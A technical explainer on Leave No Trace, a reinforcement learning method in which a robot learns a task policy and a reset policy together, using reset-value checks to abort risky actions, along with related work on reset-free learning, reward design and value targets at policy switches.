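# Leave No Trace: reinforcement learning with a task policy, a reset policy and early aborts

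## Why resets limit robot learning, and the ideas the method uses

Leave No Trace is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a program controlling a simulated one) improves by trial and error. The agent learns to do a task and to undo it at the same time, so a person seldom has to put things back between attempts. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues proposed the method in *Leave no Trace* (2017) and tested it in simulation. They called the part that undoes the task the reset policy in the 2017 text, and the "backward policy" in the version presented in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

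In one of the test tasks in Leave No Trace, a simulated arm learns to push a puck to a goal location. Early in training the arm moves more or less at random, and it eventually knocks the puck out of its own reach. The arm keeps moving, but it can't touch the puck, so it learns nothing more about pushing until something else puts the puck back. A simulator can do this with one function call, but a real arm has to wait for a person to do it.

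### The vocabulary

At each time step the agent observes a *state* $s$ (say, the positions of the arm's joints and the puck) and carries out an *action* $a$ (a set of motor commands). The world then moves, partly at random, to a new state $s'$. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the step. For the puck task it combines the puck's distance from the goal, the arm's distance from the puck and a penalty on the motor commands. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a time limit or another stopping condition. The *initial state distribution* $p_0$ describes how likely an episode is to begin in each state. In the puck task, episodes begin with the puck near its starting mark and the arm in its rest position.

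Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Eysenbach and colleagues used in their continuous control tasks, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds 1, the whole sum stays below 100. That bound is worth remembering, because a threshold of 10 on such a scale means something quite different from a threshold on a probability.

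A *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the same discounted sum for an agent that starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and follows its policy from then on. A network learns Q-values by moving its estimate for one step towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next step. After the puck has gone over the edge a few times, the estimate therefore falls for the last push, then for the push before it, until it is low while the puck is still on the table. In states unlike any the agent has visited, the estimate is closer to a guess, which is why the method trains several value networks instead of one.

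*Actor-critic* methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the Q-values, which determine how training adjusts the actor. In *off-policy* learning, a policy can learn from steps that another policy took. Leave No Trace relies on both. The task and reset policies can share their experience, because a push towards the goal also provides information about how to return the puck to its starting position. The reset policy's critic can evaluate a move before the arm makes it.

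### What ordinary training assumes

The objective above assumes that every episode begins with a fresh draw from $p_0$. Stanford's 2025 course lecture *RL for Robots* presents the standard loop (act, record, update, start again) with the remark that the automatic reset exists "only in simulation", and estimates that a real skill needs several thousand trials. If a person takes 30 seconds to put the scene back, 5,000 attempts require about 42 hours of that person's time, during which the robot collects no data. Eysenbach and colleagues identify this waiting as the bottleneck and are less concerned with slow data collection.

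Skipping the resets and letting the robot continue from wherever it is fails for two reasons, according to the Stanford lecture. The agent can explore far from the states where the task makes sense, or it can settle into a narrow set of states and stop visiting the rest. The second problem occurs even when every state is reversible, as in a simulated ball-in-cup task where Eysenbach and colleagues ran a single policy with no resets. Once the policy had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping the ball in the cup. It therefore hardly practised the catch, and it failed when they started it with the ball hanging below the cup.

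Large pre-trained models still depend on resets. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. OpenVLA succeeded 65% of the time when the scene was reset before every task, 37% when it was reset every 320 steps, and 0% when it was reset every 2,560 steps. SpatialVLA's success rates on the same schedules were 65%, 25% and 2%. Success peaked just after each reset, then fell as the objects spread out and eventually left the arm's reach.

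Part of that loss came from the arm's position rather than the objects. The models had learned from demonstrations that mostly began with the gripper in one fixed pose. Returning only the arm to that pose between tasks, which needs no person, recovered 25 percentage points for SpatialVLA at the 320-step interval and 10 at the longest one. Wu and colleagues also found that, with this arm reset, models trained at the 320-step interval coped better with unfamiliar object layouts than models trained with a reset before every task. Frequent resets therefore have a drawback even when they take no effort, because a policy that always starts from a tidy table doesn't learn from messier layouts.

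In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) used human demonstrations to train a policy for placing a cube in a tray with a low-cost physical arm. The policy worked the first time they ran it alone, but it failed all five times in a continuous loop because each attempt began wherever the last had ended. Returning the arm to its home pose between attempts fixed the problem.

Engineers have long worked around the problem case by case, using scripted reset motions, fixtures that return the object mechanically, or penalties on dangerous states. Someone has to write the rules for these penalties, and the rules need exceptions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping.

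### Can return, has not learned to return, cannot return

After a failed attempt the agent is in one of three situations, and they call for different responses.

The robot may already be able to return to its starting state by itself. For example, if a puck lies a hand's width from its starting position and the reset policy can push it back, a person doesn't need to move it.

In other cases, a way back exists but the agent hasn't learned it. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded a clear case in a ten-minute pilot session. The cube lay in the tray, within the arm's reach, but the policy for retrieving it failed twice in a row, hovering one or two centimetres above the cube without descending to grasp it. Practice or better data can fix this, and Telrandhe and Sharma later retrained the policy with 25 more demonstrations that start from failure states. In the pilot session, each failure took up to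 48 seconds, and failed attempts took up 56% of the execution time.

Sometimes no policy can return to the starting state, for example because the puck is on the floor. Such a state is irreversible, and more practice doesn't help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues) defines irreversible states as those that require outside assistance, such as when an object has been pushed off a table. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists dropped objects and departures from the workspace among the events that stop learning before the next sample.

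A missing skill and an irreversible state are hard for the agent to tell apart, because both lead to failed reset attempts and a low reset value. Leave No Trace acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether *any* policy could get back from a given state, and uses several failed resets in a row as a proxy. An agent that treats every failure as permanent asks for human help too often and never expands the set of states it can recover from, while one that treats every failure as a lack of practice can spend hours attempting an impossible reset.

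Whether a state is irreversible also depends on the robot's equipment, the actions available to it and its surroundings. A robot that can only push may be unable to recover an object that it could drag back with a gripper. Raising the edge of a table can sometimes reduce the number of irreversible states more easily than any algorithm could.

### Earlier ideas

The idea that a robot should avoid actions it can't undo is at least ten years older than Leave No Trace. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007), in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, tested it on a Khepera, a wheeled robot about 7 cm across with a ring of eight proximity sensors. The robot recorded its sensor readings, made a move, made the opposite move and compared the readings. They matched if the robot had touched nothing. When it had pushed an object, the wheel counters still returned to zero, but the reversal had failed because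 the object was further away than before.

The robot learned to predict which moves would fail this test, and most of those moves ended in collisions. It therefore learned to avoid obstacles, even though the rule doesn't mention them. A conventional learner with an explicit collision signal did about as well. With turning moves allowed, both settled after roughly 1,900 to 2,100 steps. One failure occurred when the wheels jammed on the uneven floor. The robot ended where it began, so every action looked reversible.

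The experiment was small. The robot had six possible moves, was given the reverse of each in advance, and considered only single-step reversals. Kruusmaa and colleagues also conflated two of the situations above. They write that falling downstairs is bad because the robot "does not know how to climb back", which describes a missing skill, but a robot on wheels cannot climb stairs at all.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave the idea a precise form. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setup of states, actions and rewards described earlier.) They began from *ergodicity*, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms assume it, and a helicopter that can crash violates it. Their replacement is a condition on policies. An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there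 is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

The agent starts at the home state $s_0$, follows $\pi_o$ until it is recalled at time $T$, then switches to $\pi_r$. $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the agent's beliefs ($\beta$) about how the world works ($P$), the chance of getting home must be at least $\delta$. A single return policy must work for all these possible worlds. If the way back is either up or left and the agent doesn't know which, the trip counts as unsafe even though a way back certainly exists.

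Eysenbach and colleagues loosely summarise Moldovan and Abbeel's work as calling an *action* safe if the agent can still reach every other state afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the agent can return home, and they argue explicitly against classifying single actions as safe or unsafe. They construct a small example in which the same first action belongs both to a policy that is safe at the 0.8 level and to one that is certain to reach a dead end. This matters for Leave No Trace because it tests actions one at a time. If fifty successive actions each carry a 2% risk of stranding the agent, each would pass a test that requires 98% safety, but the agent would have only about a 36% chance of completing all fifty without being stranded.

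Enforcing the exact condition is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general algorithm is known, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforced a stricter condition that a computer can handle. They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares, where it could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. At a safety level of 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did with ordinary exploration, measured by the fall in uncertainty over its height map. At 0.70, it learned about eleven times as much. So caution can help a robot explore where it might get trapped, although the rover learned much less at the stricter safety level than at the looser one.

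This method requires an explicit probabilistic model of the world and a new plan at every step. Each plan takes about six seconds to compute at the 0.98 level on a grid of 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtained similar guarantees with less computation, but also only for problems with a finite number of states. The states of a robot arm with a sliding puck cannot be listed like grid squares, because the arm's joint angles are continuous.

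In *Learning Compound Multi-Step Controllers under Unknown Dynamics* (2015), Han, Levine and Abbeel had the robot learn to reset itself. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, they trained a sequence of forward and reset policies for a complex manipulation task. In the Stanford lecture's simplified version, the robot runs the forward policy for a fixed number of steps and updates it on the task reward, then runs the backward policy for the same number of steps and updates it on a reward for returning to the start. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, still uses two independent agents in this way and reports that they are enough for moving an object between bins. In the 2015 version, however, the reset policy took over only after the forward policy had failed, which was too late if the failure had put the object on the floor.

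In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) did intervene before a failure. Their robot steered using a neural network that took camera images as input. A second network, an autoencoder trained to reproduce its input, flagged images unlike the training data, and the robot then reverted to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, it drove 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. The robot did not learn this fallback, which Eysenbach and colleagues describe as hand-engineered, and a builder would need a new one for each task. Novelty is also only a rough sign of danger, because a cliff edge may be familiar from the training data and an unfamiliar corridor may be harmless.

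Eysenbach and colleagues combined these ideas in 2017. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy learns to return the agent to states that look like draws from $p_0$. Before each forward action, the reset policy's Q-value for that action determines whether the agent takes it or an early abort hands control to the reset policy. The method replaces Moldovan and Abbeel's model and planner with a learned estimate, so it extends to continuous motion but loses their guarantee. It assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states in which the task is done. A person still has to step in when repeated reset attempts fail. This is unavoidable early in training, because the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

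## Training the forward policy and the reset policy together

Each pass through the training loop consists of a forward episode, a reset episode and a check. Eysenbach and colleagues' pseudocode for the loop reduces to six steps.

1. The forward policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$.
2. The reset policy's critic computes the reset value $Q_{reset}(s,a)$. If it is below $Q_{min}$, the forward episode ends there and the robot doesn't carry out the action.
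3. Otherwise the robot acts, observes the new state and reward, and updates the forward policy. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the episode reaches its step limit.
4. The reset policy takes over from wherever the forward policy stopped. It acts for a fixed number of steps and updates after each one.
5. The program looks at the final states of the last $N$ reset episodes. If none of them lies in $\mathcal{S}_{reset}$, the set of acceptable starting states, it asks for a manual reset.
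6. The next forward episode begins.

Nothing checks the reset policy's own actions, so it can knock the puck off the table while trying to bring it back.

When $N$ is larger than 1, the loop returns to step 1 after a failed reset attempt, and the forward policy proposes an action from a state that isn't a starting state. If the reset value there is low, an early abort immediately triggers another reset attempt. Otherwise, the forward policy practises from this unusual position.

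*Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler arrangement. The reset episode stops as soon as the robot is back at the start. By default, it can last twice as many steps as the forward episode. If it runs out of steps, a manual reset follows immediately, so every forward episode begins in a proper starting state.

The 2017 paper's pseudocode and text differ slightly on which states to test, which matters to anyone implementing the method. The pseudocode tests the *final* states of the reset episodes, while the text refers to the states the reset policy *visited*. A puck that slides through the starting area and out the other side would pass a test of visited states but fail a test of the final state. Testing the final state is safer because the next attempt starts there.

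Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can return to a starting state from a state with maximum task reward. They call this assumption weak, and it does require only one such state. In one of their grid worlds, two goals give the same reward, but the agent can never leave one of them. The task reward doesn't favor either goal, but early aborts keep the agent away from the goal it can't leave. The assumption fails for tasks like cracking an egg, where every success makes it impossible to return to the starting state.

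Training can also run into trouble when the task is possible without entering an irreversible state. Kim and colleagues trained simulated runners on a track that ends in a cliff, rewarding them for moving forward. The runner can always stop before the edge, so it can do the task without falling. But the reward kept pushing the forward policy towards the edge, and the reset critic's check sometimes failed to catch it. Manual resets kept accumulating in both cliff tasks, while they mostly levelled off in the four tasks without irreversible states.

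### Why one policy is not enough

The ball-in-cup task isolates the reset policy's contribution, because early aborts have no disaster to prevent there. A forward-only learner, which has no reset policy, hardly practised the catch. Eysenbach and colleagues also ran their two-policy method on the task without manual resets, and added episodic training as an upper bound. The two-policy method learned to catch a ball that starts out hanging below the cup.

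The forward-only learner was maximizing its reward, since letting the ball drop to practise would only have lowered it. Its training reward therefore looks excellent, and a builder has to test the policy from real starting states to notice the problem.

*Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a broader comparison on EARL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which the simulator resets the scene only once every 100,000 or 200,000 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single policy scored 0.32 at moving a mug around a table and 0 at closing a door, while simply alternating between a forward and a reset policy scored 0.94 and 1.00. However, the repeated attempts that a reset policy gives the forward policy can still all fail. On a peg insertion task, both methods scored 0, while episodic training scored 1.00.

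Learned resets are still common in reset-free learning. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists learned reset or undo behaviours among the usual components of earlier reset-free methods, although it uses vision-language models to run the practice loop instead.

### Writing a reward for the reset

The reset policy needs a reward $r_r(s)$ that is high in states where an episode is likely to start. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote this reward by hand for each of their simulated tasks.

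| Task | Forward reward | Reset reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in cup | 1 if the ball is in the cup, otherwise 0 | Negative distance to the state with the ball hanging still below the cup |
| Cliff cheetah, cliff walker | Moving forward | Distance from the origin, whether the agent is standing, penalty on motor commands |
| Pusher | Puck's distance from the goal, arm's distance from the puck, penalty on motor commands | The same, with the puck's distance from its starting mark in place of its distance from the goal |
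| Peg insertion | Negative distance to a fixed state outside the hole, penalty on motor commands | 1 if the peg is in the hole, otherwise 0, with a penalty on motor commands |

The roles in the last row are reversed. The designer wants a policy that can insert the peg, but each episode starts with the peg in the hole, so the forward policy pulls it out and the reset policy learns to insert it.

Most of these are *shaped* rewards, which give partial credit for getting closer. They speed up learning because the reset policy gets useful feedback long before its first success. But the reset value sums reward over many steps, so a state can have a high reset value from partial credit alone, even if the agent can never return to the start from it. Suppose a puck lies just out of the arm's reach but fairly near its starting mark, and this earns 0.5 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$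 the reset value of this state is about 50, well above the default abort threshold of 10 that Eysenbach and colleagues used, so the early abort would let the arm push the puck there. A builder who shapes the reset reward should calculate the reset values of known irreversible states under that reward before choosing a threshold.

A distance reward also captures only the features of the start state that its terms measure. The pusher's reset reward has no term for the arm's rest position and rewards the arm for staying near the puck, so the reset policy can score well and still leave the arm somewhere the forward policy would never have started. A reward that peaks at one point gives the reset policy no incentive to vary its final states, even though the original aim was for those states to match the whole initial state distribution.

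The sparse alternative is a reward of 1 for a completed reset and 0 for everything else. It needs no tuning, and the policy gets nothing for leaving the puck on the floor. If the episode ends as soon as the reward is given, the reset value is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the policy instead collects 1 at every step it spends at the start, the value climbs towards 100 again. Discounting also makes the value a slightly inaccurate measure of that probability, because a slow but certain return has a value below 1.

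With a sparse reset reward, the reset policy has few successes, so its reset values are low almost everywhere and early aborts take control from the forward policy almost immediately. The reset policy then practises only from states close to the start and never learns to return from further away. In the peg insertion task of Kim and colleagues, the forward share fell to 2.6% with a sparse reset reward, compared with 71.7% with a shaped one.

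### Learning the reset from examples

Kim and colleagues eliminated the reset reward. Their program saves the state at the start of every forward episode, and the reset policy learns to reach states like the saved ones. It uses recursive classification of examples, a learning rule from *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), by Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov.

Write $e_{t+}=1$ for the event that the agent is in a starting state at some later time, with later times counting for less. A classifier $C(s,a)$ learns to tell apart two groups of state-action pairs, those from which the reset policy does get back and those drawn at random from the data. With weight $p(e_{t+}=1)$ on the first group and 1 on the second, the best possible classifier is

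$$C(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)}{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)+p(s,a)} .$$

Dividing $C$ by $1-C$ cancels the denominators, and Bayes' rule turns the remainder into the quantity the abort rule needs:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=\frac{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)}{p(s,a)}=p(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a).$$

$C$ is 0.5 when return is certain and $1/3$ when the chance of return is 50%. Since a probability can't exceed 1, $C$ should never exceed 0.5, and Kim and colleagues clip it when it does.

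The program can't collect the first group directly, because it doesn't know in advance which pairs lead home. So it uses the classifier's own ratio at the next step, $w = C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$, averaged over the reset policy's next actions $a'$. With $\mathcal{CE}(C;y)$ for the cross-entropy between the prediction $C$ and the label $y$, the loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*,\,a\sim\pi_r}\big[\mathcal{CE}(C(s^*,a);\,1)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[(1+\gamma w)\,\mathcal{CE}\Big(C(s,a);\,\tfrac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}\Big)\Big].$$

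The first term pulls the classifier towards 1 on the saved starting states $s^*$. The second gives each ordinary transition a label between 0 and 1. If the next step has a ratio of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the label is $0.792/1.792 \approx 0.44$, which converts back to a ratio of 0.792. The chance of returning to a starting state from the current step is therefore the chance from the next step, slightly discounted. An ordinary critic bootstraps in the same way (estimating one state's value from the estimate for the next), but it learns from rewards instead of examples. The reset policy then learns to choose actions that raise $C$.

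Kim and colleagues average this label with a second one computed ten steps ahead, because longer look-aheads had made recursive classification more stable in the earlier work. They also show that if the reset policy is certain to return to the initial states after exactly $T$ steps and stay there, the ratio equals $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain return that takes 100 steps has a ratio of about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of an immediate return.

 

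The ratio is a probability only up to a scale factor. Examples alone can't determine how likely a state is to count as a success, because that also depends on how often such states occur. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov therefore assume that whoever collected the examples visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's data. This assumption suits resets fairly well, because the same robot supplies both the examples and the data. But their final loss also omits a constant, the overall share of success states. When starting states are rare in the data, the ratio is too high, and clipping hides the excess. A builder should compare the ratio with the measured success rate of resets before relying on a threshold.

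The method removes the need to write a reset reward for each task, weight its terms, or pick an abort threshold on a scale that changes with the task. The starting states should still form a single cluster, so that the reset policy has one objective, and the agent must receive a signal when it has returned to them.

### Recognising a completed reset

In simulation, checking whether the agent has returned to the start is easy because the program can read the true state and measure its distance from the start. For their continuous control tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues counted a reset as complete when the reset reward, scaled to run from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.7. They point out that a real robot has to infer whether it has reset from noisy sensors.

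Kim and colleagues trained a real arm, a six-joint UR3, but chose tasks in which the state was easy to measure. In one task, the arm placed a 30 cm peg fixed to its end, so the joint angles also gave the peg's position. In the other, it carried a cup holding a top-heavy stick, and they added one number to the state to record the stick's status. Measuring the state is harder when the task involves a loose object that only a camera can locate.

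*SERL* handles that case with a classifier that takes camera images and outputs the probability $p(e \mid s)$ that the robot has finished. The forward and backward agents each have their own reward of the form $\log p(e \mid s)$. With 20 human demonstrations, one wrist camera and one side camera, the two policies for moving an object between bins took 105 minutes to train, and the robot then succeeded in all 100 test trials.

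A policy that trains against a classifier may find images that the classifier wrongly accepts as successes. *SERL* offers a remedy called VICE, which adds the states the policy visits to the classifier's training data as negative examples and keeps retraining it. But once the reset policy succeeds often, real starting states appear in the data with both labels, and the classifier's output for them can fall towards one half. A fixed cut-off of, say, 0.9 would then reject good resets. A separate classifier that VICE doesn't update is safer for deciding whether a reset is complete.

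If the check rejects a good reset, a person makes an unnecessary trip. If it accepts a bad one, the forward policy starts from the wrong place and nobody comes to correct it. In the example-based version, the program also saves the bad state as an example of success, so the reset critic gradually learns to assign high values to actions that lead there.

### Which data the reset critic trains on

In Leave No Trace, the two policies share their experience. Kim and colleagues instead give each policy its own replay buffer (a store of past transitions), and they train their reset classifier only on the reset policy's transitions and the saved starting states. But the early abort uses the reset critic to evaluate actions that the forward policy proposes.

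Suppose the puck is near the edge of the table. The reset policy has been in this position before, because it takes over wherever the forward policy stops, but it has always pulled the puck inwards. If the forward policy now proposes an outward push, a reset critic trained only on reset data has no example of that action there and has to extrapolate from the inward ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error, and *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of an unseen state-action pair as "effectively a guess".

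An agent that learns online ordinarily corrects such guesses, because when the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it and the disappointing result goes into the data. Separate buffers prevent this correction. When the forward policy pushes the puck off the table, the transition goes into the forward buffer, which is not used to train the reset critic. The reset critic does learn that a puck on the floor has low value, because the reset episode starts there, but it has no data showing that a push at the table's edge leads to the floor.

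Sharing the data supplies that missing step with little extra work. The reset reward depends only on the state, so the program can compute it for forward transitions too, and recursive classification doesn't need a reward. Some extrapolation remains, because the target for a forward transition uses the action the reset policy would take in the next state, where it may never have acted. It can act there, though, whenever a switch happens nearby. With example-based resets, adding forward data also makes starting states a smaller share of the data. This changes the scale of the ratio, so the threshold needs checking again.

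Kim and colleagues got useful results with separate buffers, including on the real arm, and used an ensemble to detect unfamiliar actions. They did not compare separate buffers with a shared one, so the only support for sharing is the argument above.

### What the last state before a switch is worth

When control passes from one policy to the other, an episode ends but the environment continues. For the final step, the critic can treat the switch as terminal and use only the last reward as its target, or it can bootstrap by adding the discounted value of the next state.

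Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied this question for ordinary time limits in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a task has no deadline, only endings that are part of the environment should count as terminal. Otherwise the target for the same state sometimes includes future rewards and sometimes doesn't, and the critic learns an average of the two. With bootstrapping at the time limit, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

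Patil and colleagues extended the argument to pairs of policies. For a value function $V_\theta$, the loss with bootstrapping at a switch is

$$L_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi,\;s'\sim P_\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\big\|V_\theta(s)-(r+\gamma V_\theta(s'))\big\|\Big],$$

and the loss with terminal switches is

$$L_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi,\;s'\sim P_\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;d\sim\kappa}\Big[\big\|V_\theta(s)-(r+\gamma(1-d)V_\theta(s'))\big\|\Big].$$

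Here $\xi$ is how often each state occurs in the data, $P_\pi$ describes which states the policy's actions lead to, and $d$ is 1 if a switch ends the episode at that step. The rule $\kappa$ determines when the switch happens.

Both policies influence $\xi$ in either case. In the terminal version they also influence the target, through the average of $d$ in each state. For example, if a state gives a reward of 0.5 per step and leads to a state with a value of 50, the target with bootstrapping is 50. If switches end 10% of visits to the first state, the terminal target averages about 45, and if they end half of the visits, it averages about 25. The forward critic's targets therefore move whenever the reset policy changes the pattern of switches, even if the task and the forward policy stay the same. Likewise, the reset critic's targets move whenever the forward policy changes that pattern.

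Patil and colleagues' full method uses bootstrapping and also switches early when a policy is already competent. In their ablations on EARL, removing the bootstrapping reduced performance significantly, while removing the early switching reduced it only modestly. They expect terminal targets to be especially harmful in their method because it produces many short episodes, so a system that switches less often may lose less performance without bootstrapping.

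Those experiments don't cover blocked actions, the type of switch most distinctive of Leave No Trace, because the benchmark has no irreversible states. If the forward critic overrates a step off the cliff, the reset critic blocks that step every time, so the forward critic never receives data that would correct the mistake. If the previous step bootstraps, the overestimate spreads backwards and the forward policy keeps returning to the edge. Treating the abort as terminal prevents this when rewards are positive, because the state beside the edge loses its future value. But when rewards are negative, as with distance penalties, the terminal value of zero is higher than the value of continuing, so the forward policy learns to provoke aborts.

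Kim and colleagues add no penalty for aborts. They expect that a policy that triggers aborts before finishing the task will keep a low value and so learn to avoid them. This works only if aborting lowers the value somewhere, which plain bootstrapping does not ensure.

More recent work on driving shows that both candidates can be wrong. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a 1/10-scale car that hits walls, recovers within a few seconds and drives on. A terminal target treats each collision as the end of all future reward, which they call a hidden collision penalty. Bootstrapping as if the recovery took one step makes the opposite mistake, because it ignores the lost time. Their target bootstraps from the state after recovery and discounts by the actual delay:

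$$y=r+\gamma^{\,1+\tau_{res}}\max_{a'}Q(s_{rec},a'),$$

where $\tau_{res}$ is the number of recovery steps and $s_{rec}$ is the state in which the forward policy resumes. The car makes 20 decisions a second, so a three-second recovery takes 60 steps. At $\gamma=0.99$ the value after recovery still counts for about 55%, all of which the terminal target would discard. With this target, and with the average reward subtracted to stabilise learning, the car learned to drive substantially faster than with the conventional ones, both in simulation and on the physical vehicle.

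But Patil and colleagues used a fixed controller as their reset policy. With a learned reset policy, recovery times get shorter during training, so old transitions in the replay buffer record delays that no longer apply. The dependence between the two policies that they wanted to avoid returns, this time because the target accurately reflects what happens after a switch.

The terminal target is still sometimes the right one. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated wheeled robot continue after a collision during training but still marked the collision as terminal, because any collision ends a trial in their tests. They also left out the first collision-free step afterwards, so that value from later driving would not propagate back to the state of contact. With two collisions allowed per episode, the success rate in an unfamiliar layout rose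 from 74% to 80% after the same amount of training.

The target depends on what happens after the switch when the trained policy is in use. If a program stores the reason for each switch (time limit, abort, collision or completed reset) and the length of the recovery, it can recompute the targets without collecting new data.

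## The abort rule, step by step

Before each forward action, the program compares the reset value $Q_{reset}(s,a)$ with the abort threshold $Q_{min}$. Eysenbach and colleagues write this as a restriction on where the forward policy may explore. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all state-action pairs, the allowed pairs are

$$\mathcal{E}^*=\{(s,a)\in\mathcal{E}\;:\;Q_{reset}(s,a)>Q_{min}\},$$

and the allowed states are those with at least one allowed action:

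$$\mathcal{S}^*=\{s\;:\;(s,a)\in\mathcal{E}^*\ \text{for at least one}\ a\}.$$

A state can belong to $\mathcal{S}^*$ even if most of the actions available there fail the test. For example, when the puck is at the table's edge, an inward push may pass while an outward push fails. But the abort rule tests only the one action the forward policy proposes, and if that action fails, the forward episode ends, even if a different push from the same position would have passed.

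### What the check scores

The comparison happens before the robot moves. A puck two centimetres from the edge may still be easy to bring back, but one push can send it over, so a check on the state alone would often come too late.

The reset value also depends on the current reset policy $\pi_r$. It is $Q^{\pi_r}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi_r$. Whether a state is irreversible depends on the best possible policy, whose value, $\max_\pi Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is at least as high. So even with a perfectly accurate critic, the program refuses some harmless actions because the reset policy hasn't yet learned the way back.

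Kim and colleagues argue that the check should stop the robot before it enters a state from which the reset policy is "not yet capable of returning", as well as before it falls into a ditch or spills a cup. An update that makes the reset policy worse therefore also shrinks the allowed set.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) measures how much more room the task policy gains from a better backup policy. Yun, Li and Azizan train a backup policy to bring a vehicle back to a small region where a simple controller can hold it indefinitely. They then freeze that policy and let the task policy take only actions after which the backup still works, replacing any other action with the nearest acceptable one. In a simulated lane-keeping task with the same vehicle and lane, the set of states from which the vehicle could return in time measured 0.23 with a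 hand-designed backup policy and 0.33 with a trained one. With the trained backup policy, the vehicle's typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, because the task policy had more room to follow its course.

In a separate test with a longer time allowance, Yun and colleagues examined a slice of states and found that the trained policy could return from 98% of those from which return was possible. So the current policy can nearly match the best one, at least in a problem with three state variables and known equations of motion.

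With such equations, a program can also score the best possible return directly. In *Back to Base*, Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025) compute whether any controller can reach the target region in the time remaining while avoiding failures, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. In one example, a drone must return to its dock before the battery runs out. Their filter doesn't refuse an action just because a reset policy is inexperienced. Leave No Trace has no model of the robot's motion, so it has to rely on what the reset policy can do so far.

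### Reading the reset value as a probability

If a completed reset gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted reset value is the probability that the reset succeeds. A threshold of 0.3 then blocks any action after which that probability is below 30%.

If the return succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $T$ steps when it does, discounting lowers the score to $p\gamma^T$, and the action passes when

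$$p\,\gamma^{T}>Q_{min}.$$

If return is certain ($p=1$), this limits the number of steps to $T<\ln Q_{min}/\ln\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.1 allows about 229 steps and a threshold of 0.05 about 298. Kim and colleagues used both thresholds, with 0.05 for the cliff tasks, which have longer episodes. They describe a lower threshold as a greater "step budget" for the reset policy.

That budget may not match the actual step limit. In the paper's shorter tasks, a reset episode could last at most 200 steps. A reset that was sure to succeed but needed 210 steps would pass the check at a threshold of 0.1, then run out of time and count as a failure. A threshold of about 0.134 would have matched the 200-step limit.

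A threshold of 0.1 is a very loose limit on risk. If a successful return takes only 10 steps, the program accepts any action with more than about an 11% chance of success, even one with an 88% chance of stranding the robot.

Discounting combines delay and risk into one score, so a slow but certain reset can score the same as a faster, riskier one, and no threshold can usefully separate them. A reset that is certain to succeed in 120 steps scores $0.99^{120}\approx 0.30$. One that takes 50 steps and works 49% of the time scores $0.49\times 0.99^{50}\approx 0.30$. On the real arm that Kim and colleagues ran at 25 steps per second, the first would take under five seconds and need no human help, while the second would fail about half the time.

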